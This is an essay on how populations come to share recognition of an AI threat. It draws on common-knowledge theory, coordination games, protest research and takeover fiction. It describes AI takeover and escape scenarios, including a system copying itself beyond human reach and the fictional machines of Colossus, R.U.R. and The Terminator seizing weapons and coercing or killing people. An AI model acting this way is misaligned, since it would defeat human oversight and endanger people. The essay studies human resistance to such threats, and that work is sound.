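# Shared recognition of an AI threat as a condition for human resistance

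## What does it mean for people to recognise a threat together?

A takeover scenario is a story or forecast in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back. Novelists and film-makers have produced such scenarios for more than a century, and AI researchers now write them as forecasts. In many of them, people fight back. Organised resistance is action that many people or institutions take together to stop, disable or constrain an AI system. It seems to require that those people recognise the threat and expect one another to recognise it. Whether it does is an open question, and the answer depends on what counts as recognising a threat together.

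In the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the United States hands control of its nuclear weapons to a computer, which merges with its Soviet counterpart and then addresses the whole planet. Calling itself the voice of World Control, it offers humanity a choice between peace under its rule and death, and detonates two missiles to show that it won't tolerate interference. After the broadcast, everyone knows about the threat and knows that others know about it too.

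The novelist E. M. Forster (1909), in *The Machine Stops*, imagined people who live alone in cells while a worldwide Machine meets their every need. Most of them welcome it and treat it as something close to a god. Anyone who does not counts as "unmechanical" and faces "Homelessness", so a person who distrusts the Machine does well to keep quiet, and cannot tell how many others are keeping quiet too. In a scene near the end, which HiLobrow's *The Machine Stops (10)* (2015) reprints, the Machine is dying and a woman named Vashti opens the door of her cell. The tunnel outside is already full of people. She is almost the last in the city to have taken alarm. (Forster's Machine is breaking down, not attacking anyone, so the parallel is only with the way alarm spreads.)

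### Private, mutual and common knowledge

Philosophers and economists have exact terms for the difference between these two populations. Suppose a town's tap water has begun to taste of metal. Every household has tasted it and knows that the town's supply is at fault, but each thinks the others haven't noticed. What a single household knows is private knowledge. Since every household knows the same fact, the fact is also mutual knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) points out that mutual knowledge implies nothing about what anyone thinks the others know.

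Then the mayor announces over a loudspeaker in the square that the water is bad. Nobody learns anything new about the water, but the fault is now common knowledge, which means that each household knows that the others know, knows that the others know that it knows, and so on without end.

There are many steps between mutual knowledge and common knowledge. Suppose that, before the announcement, Mrs Ames looks through her window and sees Mr Bell grimace as he pours a glass of water down the sink. She now knows that he knows the water is faulty. He did not see her looking, so he still doesn't know whether she knows. If A is the fact that the water is faulty, and K(A) means that every household knows A, then mutual knowledge is K(A). The next level is K(K(A)), which means that every household knows that every household knows. This is false in Mrs Ames's street because Mr Bell doesn't know whether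 she knows. Common knowledge requires every statement in the series K(A), K(K(A)), K(K(K(A))) and so on to be true.

David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969) gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge, and economists took up the version that Robert Aumann published in 1976, although the sociologist Morris Friedell had worked on the idea earlier. Aumann's approach starts from the situations a person cannot rule out. Mr Bell cannot rule out that Mrs Ames has tasted nothing, and if she had tasted nothing, she could not rule out that the water is fine. These two steps form a chain from the real town to an imaginary one with good water. The fault is not common knowledge as long as any such chain exists, and the announcement breaks them all.

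Lewis argued that people need only have *reason* to believe each level in the endless series of beliefs, without ever thinking it through, and that a few conditions supply all the reasons at once. There must be an event that every household knows about. From it, each household must be able to conclude that all the others know about it too and that the water is bad. The households must also know that they reason alike. A loudspeaker announcement in the square meets these conditions, but a confidential letter to each address with the same wording does not, because a household that opens its letter does not learn what its neighbours received.

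The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lewis later thought "common knowledge" an unfortunate name, because what people hold in common may be false. The mayor may be wrong about the water, and a population could likewise come to share the belief that an AI has turned against it when the real cause was a foreign government or a broken switch.

Strict common knowledge of an AI threat is probably out of reach for any large population, because no broadcast reaches everybody and some of the people it reaches will not believe it. Theorists have worked out weaker notions for such cases, such as approximate common knowledge and common belief. For resistance, the practical approximation that matters is shared recognition, which means that enough people see the AI as the threat and expect enough others to see it and act. How many is enough depends on the task. A dozen engineers might be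 enough to halt one data centre, while a worldwide halt would take governments. The definition includes the expectation that others will act because many people will resist only alongside others.

### Four beliefs that go by one name

"Recognising the threat" can mean any of four things:

1. Something is wrong.
2. An AI is the cause.
3. The AI is acting against people, or is beyond their control.
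4. Enough other people believe this and will act.

People can hold one of these without the next, as real events show. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, mentions a cyberattack that disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026. When the post appeared, it was clear that something was wrong, but still unconfirmed whether AI had contributed. The cause of a pandemic could be even harder to establish. Scientists have not settled where COVID-19 came from, or even where the 1918 influenza began, and a pathogen designed with AI help might carry no mark of it. The AI company's records could reveal the truth, but the company may not have kept them, or may prefer to say nothing. The finding that an AI system was behind an event, rather than a human, a natural cause or an ordinary fault, is called attribution.

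Attributing an event to AI is not enough to produce the third belief. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic partly disrupted a hacking operation in which its own coding agent had carried out most of the work autonomously. The AI's involvement was clear, but human attackers had set it to work, so a reasonable observer could see the case as crime with a new tool. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* quotes Anthropic's own conclusion that the abilities that make its model useful to attackers also make it crucial for defence. Someone who accepts that conclusion will want more AI. People can also blame someone other than the AI. The post suggests that if armed robots put down a crowd, people might be angry at the manufacturer and the police department but not at the developers of the underlying models.

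The third belief also has two parts, and one can be true without the other. An AI may be hostile but easy to switch off, or it may be impossible to switch off without being hostile. People who are waiting for malice could miss the second kind.

The last gap is between being convinced of a threat and expecting others to share that conviction. An example comes well before the broadcast in *Colossus*, when the American and Soviet leaders, alarmed by the exchanges between their two computers, cut the link between them. Each computer fires a missile at the other's country. The leaders restore the link, but too late to save a Siberian oil field and a nearby town. They know exactly what happened and that the computers did it. Washington tells the public that a test missile veered off course and destroyed itself, and Moscow says that a meteorite hit the town. A handful of people hold the first three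 beliefs with near certainty, and their cover stories prevent anyone else from forming them.

The beliefs can form in a different order. The LessWrong post opens by asserting that if anyone builds superintelligence (AI more intelligent than all humans), everyone dies, and it calls for a halt based on existing arguments. That is the third belief, held as a prediction before the disaster that would make the first one obvious. It also concedes that many others are waiting for more evidence.

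### Clarity and lead time

Two measures are useful for comparing scenarios. The first, clarity, is how little reasonable doubt the signs leave about whether something is wrong, whether an AI is responsible, and whether it has turned against people or escaped their control. Metallic water has low clarity because many things could cause it. Clarity is close to its highest when a computer broadcasts its terms and then blows up two missiles.

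Lead time is the time between shared recognition and the point of no return, after which people can no longer prevent the loss of control. Counting from the first sign of the threat greatly overstates it. If the households first taste metal in March, the mayor speaks in June and the damage becomes permanent in July, the town has one month to act together, whatever individual households knew in the spring. With AI, the point of no return is also hard to identify, because it may pass without any visible event. For instance, a system might copy itself to machines that nobody will ever trace. If shared recognition comes after that, the lead time is negative.

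*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists criteria for an effective warning, and several of them fit these measures. The event must be attributable to AI, which is part of clarity. The post adds that people need only perceive AI as responsible, even if it wasn't, which is Lewis's worry about false common belief again. The event must also be timely, coming before the window for an effective preventive response closes. And it should be sudden, so that a society experiences "a moment" instead of slowly getting used to each new step. Suddenness matters more for shared recognition than for private belief, because a slow change can persuade any number of people one at a time and leave each of them unsure whether the others are persuaded.

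A warning can also use up the time it was supposed to provide. In the post's example, a severe pandemic might occupy governments so completely that they have no attention left for AI, while AI development continues at nearly the same speed.

### Fire alarms, warning shots and declarations

Writers on AI risk use several terms for the event that wakes people up, and they use them inconsistently.

The term "fire alarm" comes from a 2017 essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that there will be no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability in every area. As Grace (2021) restates his idea, a fire alarm is an event that makes it common knowledge that acting on the danger is socially acceptable instead of embarrassing, even if the event is not good evidence of a fire. Grace doubts that real fire alarms work this way, but the concept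 is still useful because one can ask whether any event had that effect. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an explainer from AISafety.info, uses the term for a display of AI capability that signals AGI may be close, typically without damage or misbehaviour. It also notes that some later writers dropped the social psychology. That seems a mistake, because without it a fire alarm is only an impressive result, and machines have produced many of those (at chess and Go, for instance) without any general agreement that AGI was near.

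"Warning shot" has the opposite problem, because the usual definitions require too much. *What is a "warning shot"?*, also from AISafety.info, traces the term in AI safety to a 2019 article by the researcher Paul Christiano and defines it as an AI-caused event that greatly increases concern about existential risk, roughly the risk of human extinction or something equally final. Its example is an AI that tries to take over a data centre and is stopped in time. The topic entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, requires a much more severe event, a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk by raising concern about later catastrophes. Under both definitions, an incident that everybody ignored would not count, so it would make no sense to ask how often warning shots fail. A better definition leaves the reaction open and calls a warning shot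 a harmful or alarming AI incident, short of catastrophe, that *could* lead people to act against a larger danger.

Even so, somebody has to judge that the larger danger exists. A commenter on *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* quotes the essayist Gwern, who was reacting to the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, as saying that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". The same incident can look like a warning shot to one person and a minor, easily patched bug to another. This is a fair point about nearly every AI incident so far, and it's the main reason to distinguish warning shots from declarations of hostility, which are open statements or attacks by an AI that leave no reasonable doubt about who is acting and against whom.

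| | What makes an event one | Does an AI have to misbehave? | Does everyone know that everyone has received it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire alarm | It makes acting on the danger socially acceptable | No | Yes, by definition |
| Warning shot | It is an incident short of catastrophe that points to a larger danger | Usually | Often not |
| Declaration of hostility | It removes reasonable doubt about who is acting and against whom | Yes | Only if it is public |

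A single event can be more than one of these, or different things to different people. The two leaders in *Colossus* see the missile exchange as a declaration of hostility. Everyone else takes it for an accident and a meteorite, so it doesn't act as a fire alarm. The later broadcast is both a declaration and a fire alarm, and films tend to combine the two in this way. Outside fiction they could easily happen separately. A government might act on weak evidence and order every data centre in the country to shut down, which would be a fire alarm without a declaration.

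### Five questions for any story

The same five questions can be put to a novel, an expert forecast or a news report:

1. What signs appear?
2. Who sees them?
3. Does anyone name the AI as the cause?
4. Does everyone know that everyone knows?
5. How much time is left?

Just after the missile exchange in *Colossus*, the sign of the threat is a ruined town. Anyone can see it, but only the two governments and their scientists know what ruined it. Nobody publicly blames a computer, so there is no common knowledge of the threat outside that group. Whether there is enough time to act is harder to answer. The governments believe there is, and they plan to spend three years secretly replacing the missiles' triggers with fakes, but Colossus is watching them do it.

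## Why do people who see a danger wait for others to act?

Suppose a private company supplies the town with the metallic water, and the households want it to replace the pipes. They could refuse to pay their bills. The company will have to give in if most of them refuse, but if only a few do, it will cut off their water and send debt collectors. So a household can be certain that the water is bad and still pay on time, because it is unsure whether enough of its neighbours will refuse.

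Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can bring down a stag only if they work together but can each catch a hare alone.

### The price of going first

Let joining the payment strike be worth b to a household if enough others join, and let it cost c if they don't. Staying out pays 0 either way. If the household thinks there is a chance p that enough others will join, then joining is worth, on average,

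pb − (1 − p)c

Suppose a household that joins a strike gains b if the strike succeeds and loses its water supply, a loss of c, if it fails. If the chance of success is p, the household's expected gain from joining is pb − (1 − p)c, which is above zero only when p is greater than c/(b + c). If b is 1 and c is 4, the household joins only if it thinks the strike is more than 80% likely to succeed.

The game can settle in two ways. If every household expects the others to strike, they all strike and each gains 1. If they all expect the others to pay, they all pay and gain nothing, and no household could have done better by striking alone.

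Better evidence of the danger has a limited effect on whether people act. A household that is only half convinced that the water is harmful might value new pipes at 0.5 instead of 1, so it would need to be 4/4.5, or about 89%, sure that enough others will join before it acts. A conclusive laboratory report would lower that bar to 80%, and a second report would not lower it further. After that, the household needs either news about its neighbours or a smaller loss if the effort fails. A strike fund that halved the loss would lower the bar to 67%, and a pledge that binds only once enough others have signed would remove most of the loss.

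An engineer who believes her company is training a dangerous AI system faces the same calculation when she considers refusing to work on it. The training stops if all her colleagues refuse too, but if she refuses alone, she loses her job and somebody else does the work.

### One missing person

People differ in what they stand to lose, so some will act earlier than others. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) described each person by a threshold, the number of others who must already be acting before that person joins. Teachers without tenure, for instance, would probably wait for more colleagues to strike than teachers with tenure would.

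His best-known example is a crowd of 100 people in a square, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins in. That makes two rioters, so the person with threshold 2 joins as well, and this continues until all 100 people riot.

If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first rioter would still break the window, but nobody would be willing to be the second. The two people who now have a threshold of 2 would join only after seeing two rioters, so the riot would end with one. Newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as respectable citizens watching a madman, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

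Let F(x) be the share of the crowd with a threshold of x or lower, and let r be the share already rioting. A moment later, the share rioting is F(r), and the riot stops growing where F(r) = r. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve around an average of 25. In his model, about four people riot when the standard deviation is 12, but nearly everyone joins when it is 13.

As Macy and Evtushenko put it, Granovetter shifted attention from the average level of interest in collective behaviour to its distribution. An opinion poll mostly measures the average. If a poll found that 70% of people want to halt AI development, we would still know very little about whether a strike at an AI company would spread past the first ten people.

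A one-person gap stops the chain in the model because everyone counts the rioters correctly and nobody acts on impulse. In a real square, somebody would misjudge the numbers or throw a stone by accident, and the chain would start again. Accidents are less likely to bridge a wide gap. If a few dozen activists are willing to act alone, and everyone else wants to see a million people in the streets first, probably nobody will join them.

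### People who hide what they think

People in Granovetter's square can see who is rioting, but not who would like to. The economist Timur Kuran built a theory of revolutions on this, in articles from 1989 onwards and in his book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He uses the term "preference falsification" for saying one thing in public while wanting another in private. One of his examples, borrowed from the Czech writer Václav Havel, is a greengrocer who puts a communist slogan in his shop window because it would be risky not to. His sign makes the regime look a little more popular to the next shopkeeper, who has put up a sign for the same reason.

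In Kuran's account, each person weighs the punishment for speaking out against the discomfort of lying. The punishment shrinks as the opposition grows, so each person has a threshold, as in Granovetter's model, and will speak once the opposition is large enough. These thresholds can fall without anyone noticing, because people who privately become more disgusted with the regime still display its slogans in public. One more person speaking out can then prompt others to join until everyone has, even if the same act a year earlier would have prompted only a few.

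Kuran used this to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone, including the people who took part. In a survey of East Germans a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, about three-quarters said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

The theory is hard to test. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, point out that researchers have usually studied such movements after they became large and successful, and that people's later accounts of their earlier beliefs are likely to reflect the outcome. The East German survey has this problem. Hidden discontent can also explain any calm or any revolt after the fact. Still, the theory gives a good reason not to treat silence as consent. Staff at an AI company might be in a milder version of the greengrocer's position if each of them privately fears the system they are building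 and mistakes the others' cheerfulness for conviction.

### Seeing that others have seen

People in this position need a way to reveal themselves to one another all at once. The political scientist Michael Chwe argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies exist in large part to do this. The crowd at a coronation already knows that the king is being crowned, but each person there also sees everyone else watching. Chwe applied the idea to advertising too. A product that is useful only if other people buy it, such as a computer that runs its own kind of software, is well suited to a Super Bowl advertisement, because each viewer knows that many others are watching.

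Chwe also worked out when private conversation can have the same effect. Suppose four friends will each go to a protest only if they are sure that at least two of the others will go. Each knows this only about the friends they talk to. Ana talks to Bo, Bo to Cho, Cho to Dev, and Dev to Ana, so the conversations form a ring.

Ana knows that Bo and Dev are willing, which makes three people including her, and three is enough. But Bo doesn't talk to Dev, and Ana doesn't talk to Cho. For all Ana knows, Cho is unwilling, in which case Bo knows of only two willing people, himself and Ana, and will stay at home. So Ana stays at home. The others reason in the same way and nobody goes, even though all four are willing and each knows of enough willing people.

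Now suppose there are still four conversations, but Ana, Bo and Cho all talk to one another and Dev talks only to Cho. Ana, Bo and Cho each know that the other two are willing, and each knows that the others know it, so they go. A close group, such as a union branch or a research team, can therefore organise through private talk. Strangers connected by a long chain of acquaintances will usually need something public.

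### Twenty confirmations and no action

Even if the strangers send more messages to make up for this, they can still fail badly. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed this in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), which studies two players who will gain if they act together, only one of whom learns that the time has come. The game is abstract, but it is easy to fit to a story about AI.

Nora in Oslo and Tom in Toronto run the two data centres that host an AI system. If the system goes rogue, they can stop it only by cutting the power at both sites on the same night. If both do so, each gains 1. An engineer who cuts the power alone, or when the system has not gone rogue, loses 4. An engineer who does nothing gains 0. These are the same payoffs as in the water strike, so cutting the power is worthwhile only for an engineer who is more than 80% sure that the other will do the same.

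Only Nora's instruments can detect a rogue system. If they do, her computer automatically emails Tom's. Tom's computer confirms, Nora's confirms the confirmation, and so on until an email goes missing, which happens to one email in 100. Each engineer sees only a counter of the emails their own computer has sent.

1. **Nora's counter shows 0.** Nothing is wrong, so she leaves the power on.
2. **Tom's counter shows 0.** Either nothing is wrong, or something is wrong and Nora's first email went missing. Ordinary nights are far more common than missing emails about rogue ones, so he leaves the power on.
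3. **Nora's counter shows 1.** She knows the system has gone rogue, but she has had no reply. Either her email went missing, which had a chance of 1 in 100, or it arrived and Tom's reply went missing, which had a chance of 99/100 × 1/100. These are almost equal, and they leave a 50.25% chance that Tom received nothing. In that case his counter shows 0 and he does nothing, by step 2. So the chance that he acts is at most 49.75%. Nora needs 80%, and she leaves the power on.
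4. **Tom's counter shows 1.** He knows about the rogue system and knows that Nora knows. But either his reply went missing, in which case Nora's counter shows 1 and she does nothing, or her next email did. Again the chance that she acts is under half, and he leaves the power on.

The same reasoning applies to Nora at 2, Tom at 2, Nora at 3 and every number after that. On about four rogue nights out of five, at least twenty emails get through. Both engineers are then certain of the danger, each knows that the other knows, each knows that the other knows *that*, and so on through many levels, but neither touches the switch.

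*Faulty Communication*, a later analysis of the game, finds that the result still holds when the timing is more realistic. It also holds with more than two players who have public meetings but never all meet at once, as is the case in most large movements.

Hardly anyone would behave like Nora and Tom. People lose track after two or three layers of "she knows that he knows", which seems to help here. If Tom treats twenty confirmations as enough, and Nora expects him to, both can cut the power.

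### How sure is sure enough?

Even engineers who reason perfectly can coordinate if a mediator informs them both in the same way, as in *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003). In the data-centre story, a dispatcher would detect the problem and send one email to Nora and one to Tom, with no confirmations. When Nora's email arrives, she is 99% sure that Tom's did too, which is well above the 80% threshold, c/(b + c). If they have agreed to act on the email, both will, even though neither knows for certain that the other has heard about the problem. The plan works as long as fewer than 20% of emails go missing.

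The twenty confirmations failed because each engineer always faced roughly even odds that the other was one confirmation behind, not because their number was finite.

Dov Monderer and Dov Samet gave the general version of this answer in 1989, the same year as Rubinstein's paper. They replaced knowledge with belief at some probability p. A fact is common p-belief if everyone thinks it at least p likely, everyone thinks it at least p likely that everyone thinks so, and so on without end. A simple test avoids having to check every level. It is enough to find an event that implies the fact and that, whenever it happens, leaves everyone at least p sure that it has happened. "The dispatcher's emails both arrived" passes the test at 99%. Monderer and Samet proved that when p is close to 1, people can behave almost as they would under common knowledge.

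With the payoffs used here, shared recognition roughly means that people have a signal that leaves them more than 80% confident that enough others have received it and will act on it. They need less confidence when c is smaller.

Lederman (2017), in *Uncommon Knowledge*, argues that people never have even approximate common knowledge, including about an object in plain sight of everyone present. If he is right, people coordinate successfully every day with less than the theory requires, and people resisting an AI could do the same.

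A less comforting answer comes from the theory of global games. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin developed it from the late 1990s, building on earlier work by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme. According to Cantoni and colleagues, most recent models of protest in political economy are global games or something similar. The theory starts from small differences in what people believe.

If the payment strike needs a share t of the town to succeed, and it is common knowledge that t is 50%, both outcomes are possible, as before. But suppose each household has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of t. Households with low estimates join and those with high estimates don't, with a borderline household in between. As far as the borderline household knows, the share of households more optimistic than itself is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Those more optimistic households are the ones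 who will join, so the chance that enough will join is 1 − t. For a borderline household this chance must be exactly 80%, so the borderline is at t = 20%.

The town therefore strikes only if a fifth of the households or fewer would be enough for the strike to succeed, however small the errors are. Even if every household were almost sure that half the town would be enough, and that they would all be better off if they went on strike, they would all still pay their bills.

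Each household learns from a public signal about the others' estimates as well as about t. If the signal is accurate enough, a successful strike becomes possible again, though not guaranteed. Morris and Shin also showed that people in such games give public information more weight than its accuracy justifies. This can work against resistance. A calm government statement could keep people at home despite their own evidence of danger, because each expects the others to believe it.

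### Loudspeakers and messengers

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people respond to these differences. In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) asked people to choose between working alone for a guaranteed profit and working with a partner for a larger one, which they would get only if the partner also chose to work together. Medical Xpress (2015) describes the players as a butcher and a baker.

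The experimenters varied how the players heard about the possible joint profit. With private knowledge, each partner got the news separately. With shared knowledge, a messenger told both partners, and a player learned something about what the partner knew, but only to a limited depth. With common knowledge, a loudspeaker announced it to everybody. More people took the risk of working together after the loudspeaker announcement than in either other condition. Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative* reports four experiments with 1,033 people in all, so the result doesn't depend on a single small sample. The stakes were low, though, and each player had to worry about only one other person.

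A loudspeaker announcement might coordinate people without anyone thinking about what the others know. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, compare this possibility to corals, which release their eggs and sperm together by the full moon, presumably without thinking about other corals. They tested directly whether people think about what others know. In their first study, 60 people read stories about two characters, such as neighbours who see a car crash, and judged what one of them believed. When the neighbours had watched the crash together, readers were on average 88% certain that the character knew about it and 73% certain of a belief with six layers of "she knows that he knows". They were far less certain about the deeper beliefs when the neighbours had learned of the crash separately.

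The researchers then gave readers a sentence with 18 layers, too many for anyone to follow, and asked whether the character would still be justified in believing it. In a second study with 57 people and animated videos, 89.5% said yes when the characters had witnessed the event openly together, compared with 17.5% when each had seen it in private. People seem to treat an open event as justifying the whole endless series of beliefs at once, much as David Lewis supposed.

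The 17.5% were wrong, because a character who saw the event privately had no reason to think the other character knew about it. Two of the three researchers made a similar mistake when designing the study, and the third caught it. In a real emergency, a person who makes this mistake might act expecting support and get none, or do nothing because they are confident that someone else is already dealing with the danger.

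### When a bigger crowd keeps people at home

In the strike described so far, a household that keeps paying its bills gets 0 even if the strike succeeds. That is odd for a water supply, because new pipes would serve the whole town, including households that kept paying and risked nothing. Suppose instead that such a household gets 1.1 when the strike succeeds without it, which is the full benefit plus a little for avoiding the trouble.

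| Other households on strike | Joining pays | Staying out pays, original game | Staying out pays, with free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few, even if you join | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| One short of enough | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Enough without you | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |

In the original game, news that more neighbours are joining can only make joining more attractive. With free-riding, such news makes joining more attractive up to a point, then less attractive. A household that is sure the strike has enough support will stay out, because joining makes sense only if it might decide whether the strike succeeds.

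Cantoni and colleagues looked for this effect among students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology before the pro-democracy march of 1 July 2016. A week ahead, they asked students whether they planned to march and to guess what share of the other survey participants planned to, with a bonus for accuracy. On the day before the march, they told a random two-thirds of the students the true figure, which was 17%. Two weeks after the march, they asked who had gone. The analysis covers the 1,234 students from Hong Kong who answered all three surveys.

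Among students who had underestimated the march's popularity, the figure raised their forecast of turnout among fellow students by 4.5 percentage points and made them 2.1 points *less* likely to march. Among those who had overestimated it, the figure lowered the forecast by 9.5 points and made them 6.4 points *more* likely to march. Across both groups, each extra point of expected turnout reduced a student's own chance of marching by about half a point.

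These estimates depend on very few people, since only 37 students (3%) marched. Among those who had guessed too high, the percentages imply 1 marcher out of the 113 who did not hear the true figure and 18 out of the 248 who did. But students who had guessed too high and those who had guessed too low moved in opposite directions, as free-riding predicts, and the most likely distortions would have hidden the effect. A student who wanted to please the researchers, or who took a march's popularity as a sign of its quality, would have been more willing to go after learning that many others were going.

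Free-riding may not be the only cause. The students thought a larger protest was more likely to succeed but also more likely to provoke a violent crackdown. Marching in a small crowd may also show more commitment, which would appeal to people who want their friends to see how strongly they feel.

Friends seem to have the opposite effect from strangers. In a related Hong Kong experiment, reported in *Persistent Political Engagement* (2019), Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues indirectly paid some students to attend one protest. Those students were more likely to attend another protest a year later, although their political views had not changed. This increase appeared when enough people in a student's own social circle had also been paid.

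The incentive to free-ride would remain even if the danger were an AI takeover, because people who stayed at home would also survive if resistance succeeded. Counting survival as a benefit of joining makes b enormous, and at b = 100 and c = 4 the bar from the original game falls below 4%. But a self-interested person should consider only the difference that their own participation makes. In a crowd of a million, that difference is close to nothing, while the risk of arrest or dismissal is as large as ever.

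Common knowledge of a danger can make people more likely to wait for others to act. In experiments that Thomas, De Freitas, DeScioli and Pinker published in 2016, a fictional person needed help from at least one volunteer. When the need was common knowledge, people in groups of five were less likely to help than people in groups of two. Those who didn't help knew that help was needed but left it to somebody else, unlike the students in the smoke-filled-room experiment, who took one another's calm as a sign of safety. A public warning is useful when a task needs many people, but if one engineer could shut down an AI system alone, it might be better to tell only her.

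Cantoni and colleagues expect free-riding to matter most in long-running movements under governments that tolerate protest. In one-off protests that end with either the fall of a dictator or the crushing of the movement, they think the expectation of a large turnout may draw in more people than it keeps away. Resistance to AI could take either form. A yearly march for stricter AI laws would resemble the Hong Kong case, and its organisers might be wise not to publicise a high expected turnout, since that could lead supporters to stay at home. An attempt to shut down a hostile system would be closer to the one-off revolt, because there might be no second attempt to join.

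## What do stories in which the AI declares its hostility assume?

If an AI announced that it was at war with humanity, many of the doubts that stop a water strike would disappear. Nobody would wonder whether the danger was real or whether their neighbours had heard about it. Stories of AI takeover often include such an announcement, or an attack so open that it has the same effect. But in four well-known examples, people become certain who their enemy is only after the machines have taken control of the weapons.

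### When people learn who the enemy is

In Capek's 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, artificial workers from an island factory take over the world's labour. The play gave English the word "robot".

The people who run the factory see many signs of trouble. Some robots have violent fits, and one of them, Radius, smashes statues and tells the general manager's wife, Helena, that he wants to be "master over people". Human births have stopped. Universities petition for fewer robots, while governments order more of them for their armies. When Helena asks whether anyone has demanded a complete halt, the factory's scientist, Dr Gall, replies, "No one has courage," and says people would stone anyone who tried. Her husband, Domin, had ordered a warship six months earlier in case the managers needed to escape.

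Then a steamer brings news that robots in Le Havre have formed an organisation and appealed to robots everywhere. They have seized the firearms, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships, and they outnumber people by at least a thousand to one. But when a mail boat arrives on schedule, the managers decide that the revolt must have failed, and they celebrate with a drink. The boat carries only bales of handbills in which the robots declare man an enemy and order the killing of every human being. By the time Domin reads one, robots have boarded his warship and surrounded the house.

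The handbill contains orders for robots, not a message to humanity, and people learn of the orders only by picking up a copy. According to Seton Hill University's *RUR*, a specially modified robot like Radius wrote it. For the robots, the handbill works like the mayor's loudspeaker, because each reader learns that robots all over the world have the same orders. A factory whistle then signals when to attack.

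Just before he sees the handbill, Domin is planning factories in every country to make robots of different colours and languages, so that they cannot understand one another and unite. The humans are much worse at sharing information among themselves. Domin meant to bargain with the secret formula for making robots, but he never told Helena, and she has just burned it.

In *Colossus*, people lose their chance to resist on the first day. The machine sits deep inside the Rocky Mountains with its own reactor and a radioactive moat, so nobody can attack it, and the President presents it to the nation as the perfect defence. The American and Soviet leaders later cut the link between their computers because they are worried about leaking military secrets to each other. Once they understand that the machines are the threat, they have no safe way to act. In the film, the computers threaten Moscow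 to make Soviet agents kill the Soviet machine's designer, and Colossus has programmers shot for trying to overload it. Colossus broadcasts to the world only after the experts who might have stopped it have tried and failed. In D. F. Jones's 1966 novel, the announcement comes slightly earlier, before the plan to sabotage the missiles collapses, but the outcome is the same.

The war in James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984) begins with a nuclear strike. In dialogue that Filmsite's *The Terminator (1984)* reproduces, Kyle Reese, a soldier who has travelled back from 2029, says of the survivors, "Nobody even knew who started it." They cannot tell from the missiles who launched them, and Skynet, the computer network responsible, was supposed to be defending one group of humans against another. They learn who the enemy is when patrol machines hunt them down and put them in camps. John Connor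 then organises a resistance, which has smashed Skynet's defences by 2029. Because the resistance wins, Skynet never gains irreversible control, but most of humanity has died by then.

Reese also brings an explicit warning to 1984, years before the war. A police psychologist calls him "a loon", and when the Terminator survives gunshots and punches through a windscreen, the officers put it down to a bulletproof vest and drugs. Reese persuades only Sarah, Connor's future mother, who has enough notice to raise her son to lead the resistance but can't prevent the war. In *Nuclear Holocausts*, a study of atomic war in fiction, Brians finds it strange that an escapist film takes for granted that most people are about to die and that nobody can do anything about it.

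Daniel H. Wilson's novel *Robopocalypse* (2011) comes closest to how a real crisis might build up. In its first part, "Isolated Incidents", a domestic robot attacks workers in a frozen-yogurt shop, a military robot opens fire on civilians in Afghanistan, and a doll threatens the child who owns it. Most witnesses see a single malfunction, and nobody can connect them all to Archos, the AI responsible. At "Zero Hour", Archos turns cars, lifts and domestic robots against people everywhere at once. Nobody can mistake this for a series of malfunctions, but survivors take much longer to learn that a single AI is in command and where to find it. They survive that long partly because machines designed for roads and buildings struggle on rough ground. Several pockets of resistance form, including one in the Osage Nation in Oklahoma, and they eventually win with the help of robots that have broken free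 of Archos.

| | What people could have noticed earlier | What makes the enemy clear | What people can still do by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* | Violent robots, no more births | A handbill written for robots | Barricade a house; one man survives |
| *Colossus* | A missile exchange that governments cover up | A broadcast to the world | Obey |
| *The Terminator* | Reese's warning | Patrol machines and camps, after a nuclear war | Fight for years from the ruins |
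| *Robopocalypse* | Scattered attacks by robots | A simultaneous attack everywhere | Flee the cities, regroup and fight |

By the end of each story, the signs are about as clear as they could be, but lead time is negative in *Colossus* and probably in *R.U.R.* In the other two stories, people have time only because the machines fail to defeat humanity completely. Humanity's chances in these plots depend mostly on what the author leaves outside the machines' reach.

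### What the announcement does for the plot

When an AI declares its hostility, people know who is responsible without an investigation. In *Colossus*, the public believes that a meteorite destroyed a Siberian town until Colossus reveals the truth in a broadcast. Before then, a scientist who wanted to correct the story would have needed documents, witnesses and a newspaper willing to risk printing it.

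Once the machines attack, people can also call them dangerous without fear of looking foolish. Before the attack, Gall knows that anyone who demanded an end to robot production would face a mob, and Reese's accurate account of Skynet gets him a psychiatric assessment.

Strangers then have a reason to trust one another. A survivor in the ruins of Los Angeles who meets a stranger can guess which side the stranger is on without a long conversation. (The guess can be wrong, because some of the machines look human. In one of the film's scenes of the future war, a Terminator gets into a crowded shelter and opens fire.) So a declaration gives people three of the four beliefs involved in recognising a threat and only part of the fourth, because they know that everyone else sees the danger but still have to guess who will act.

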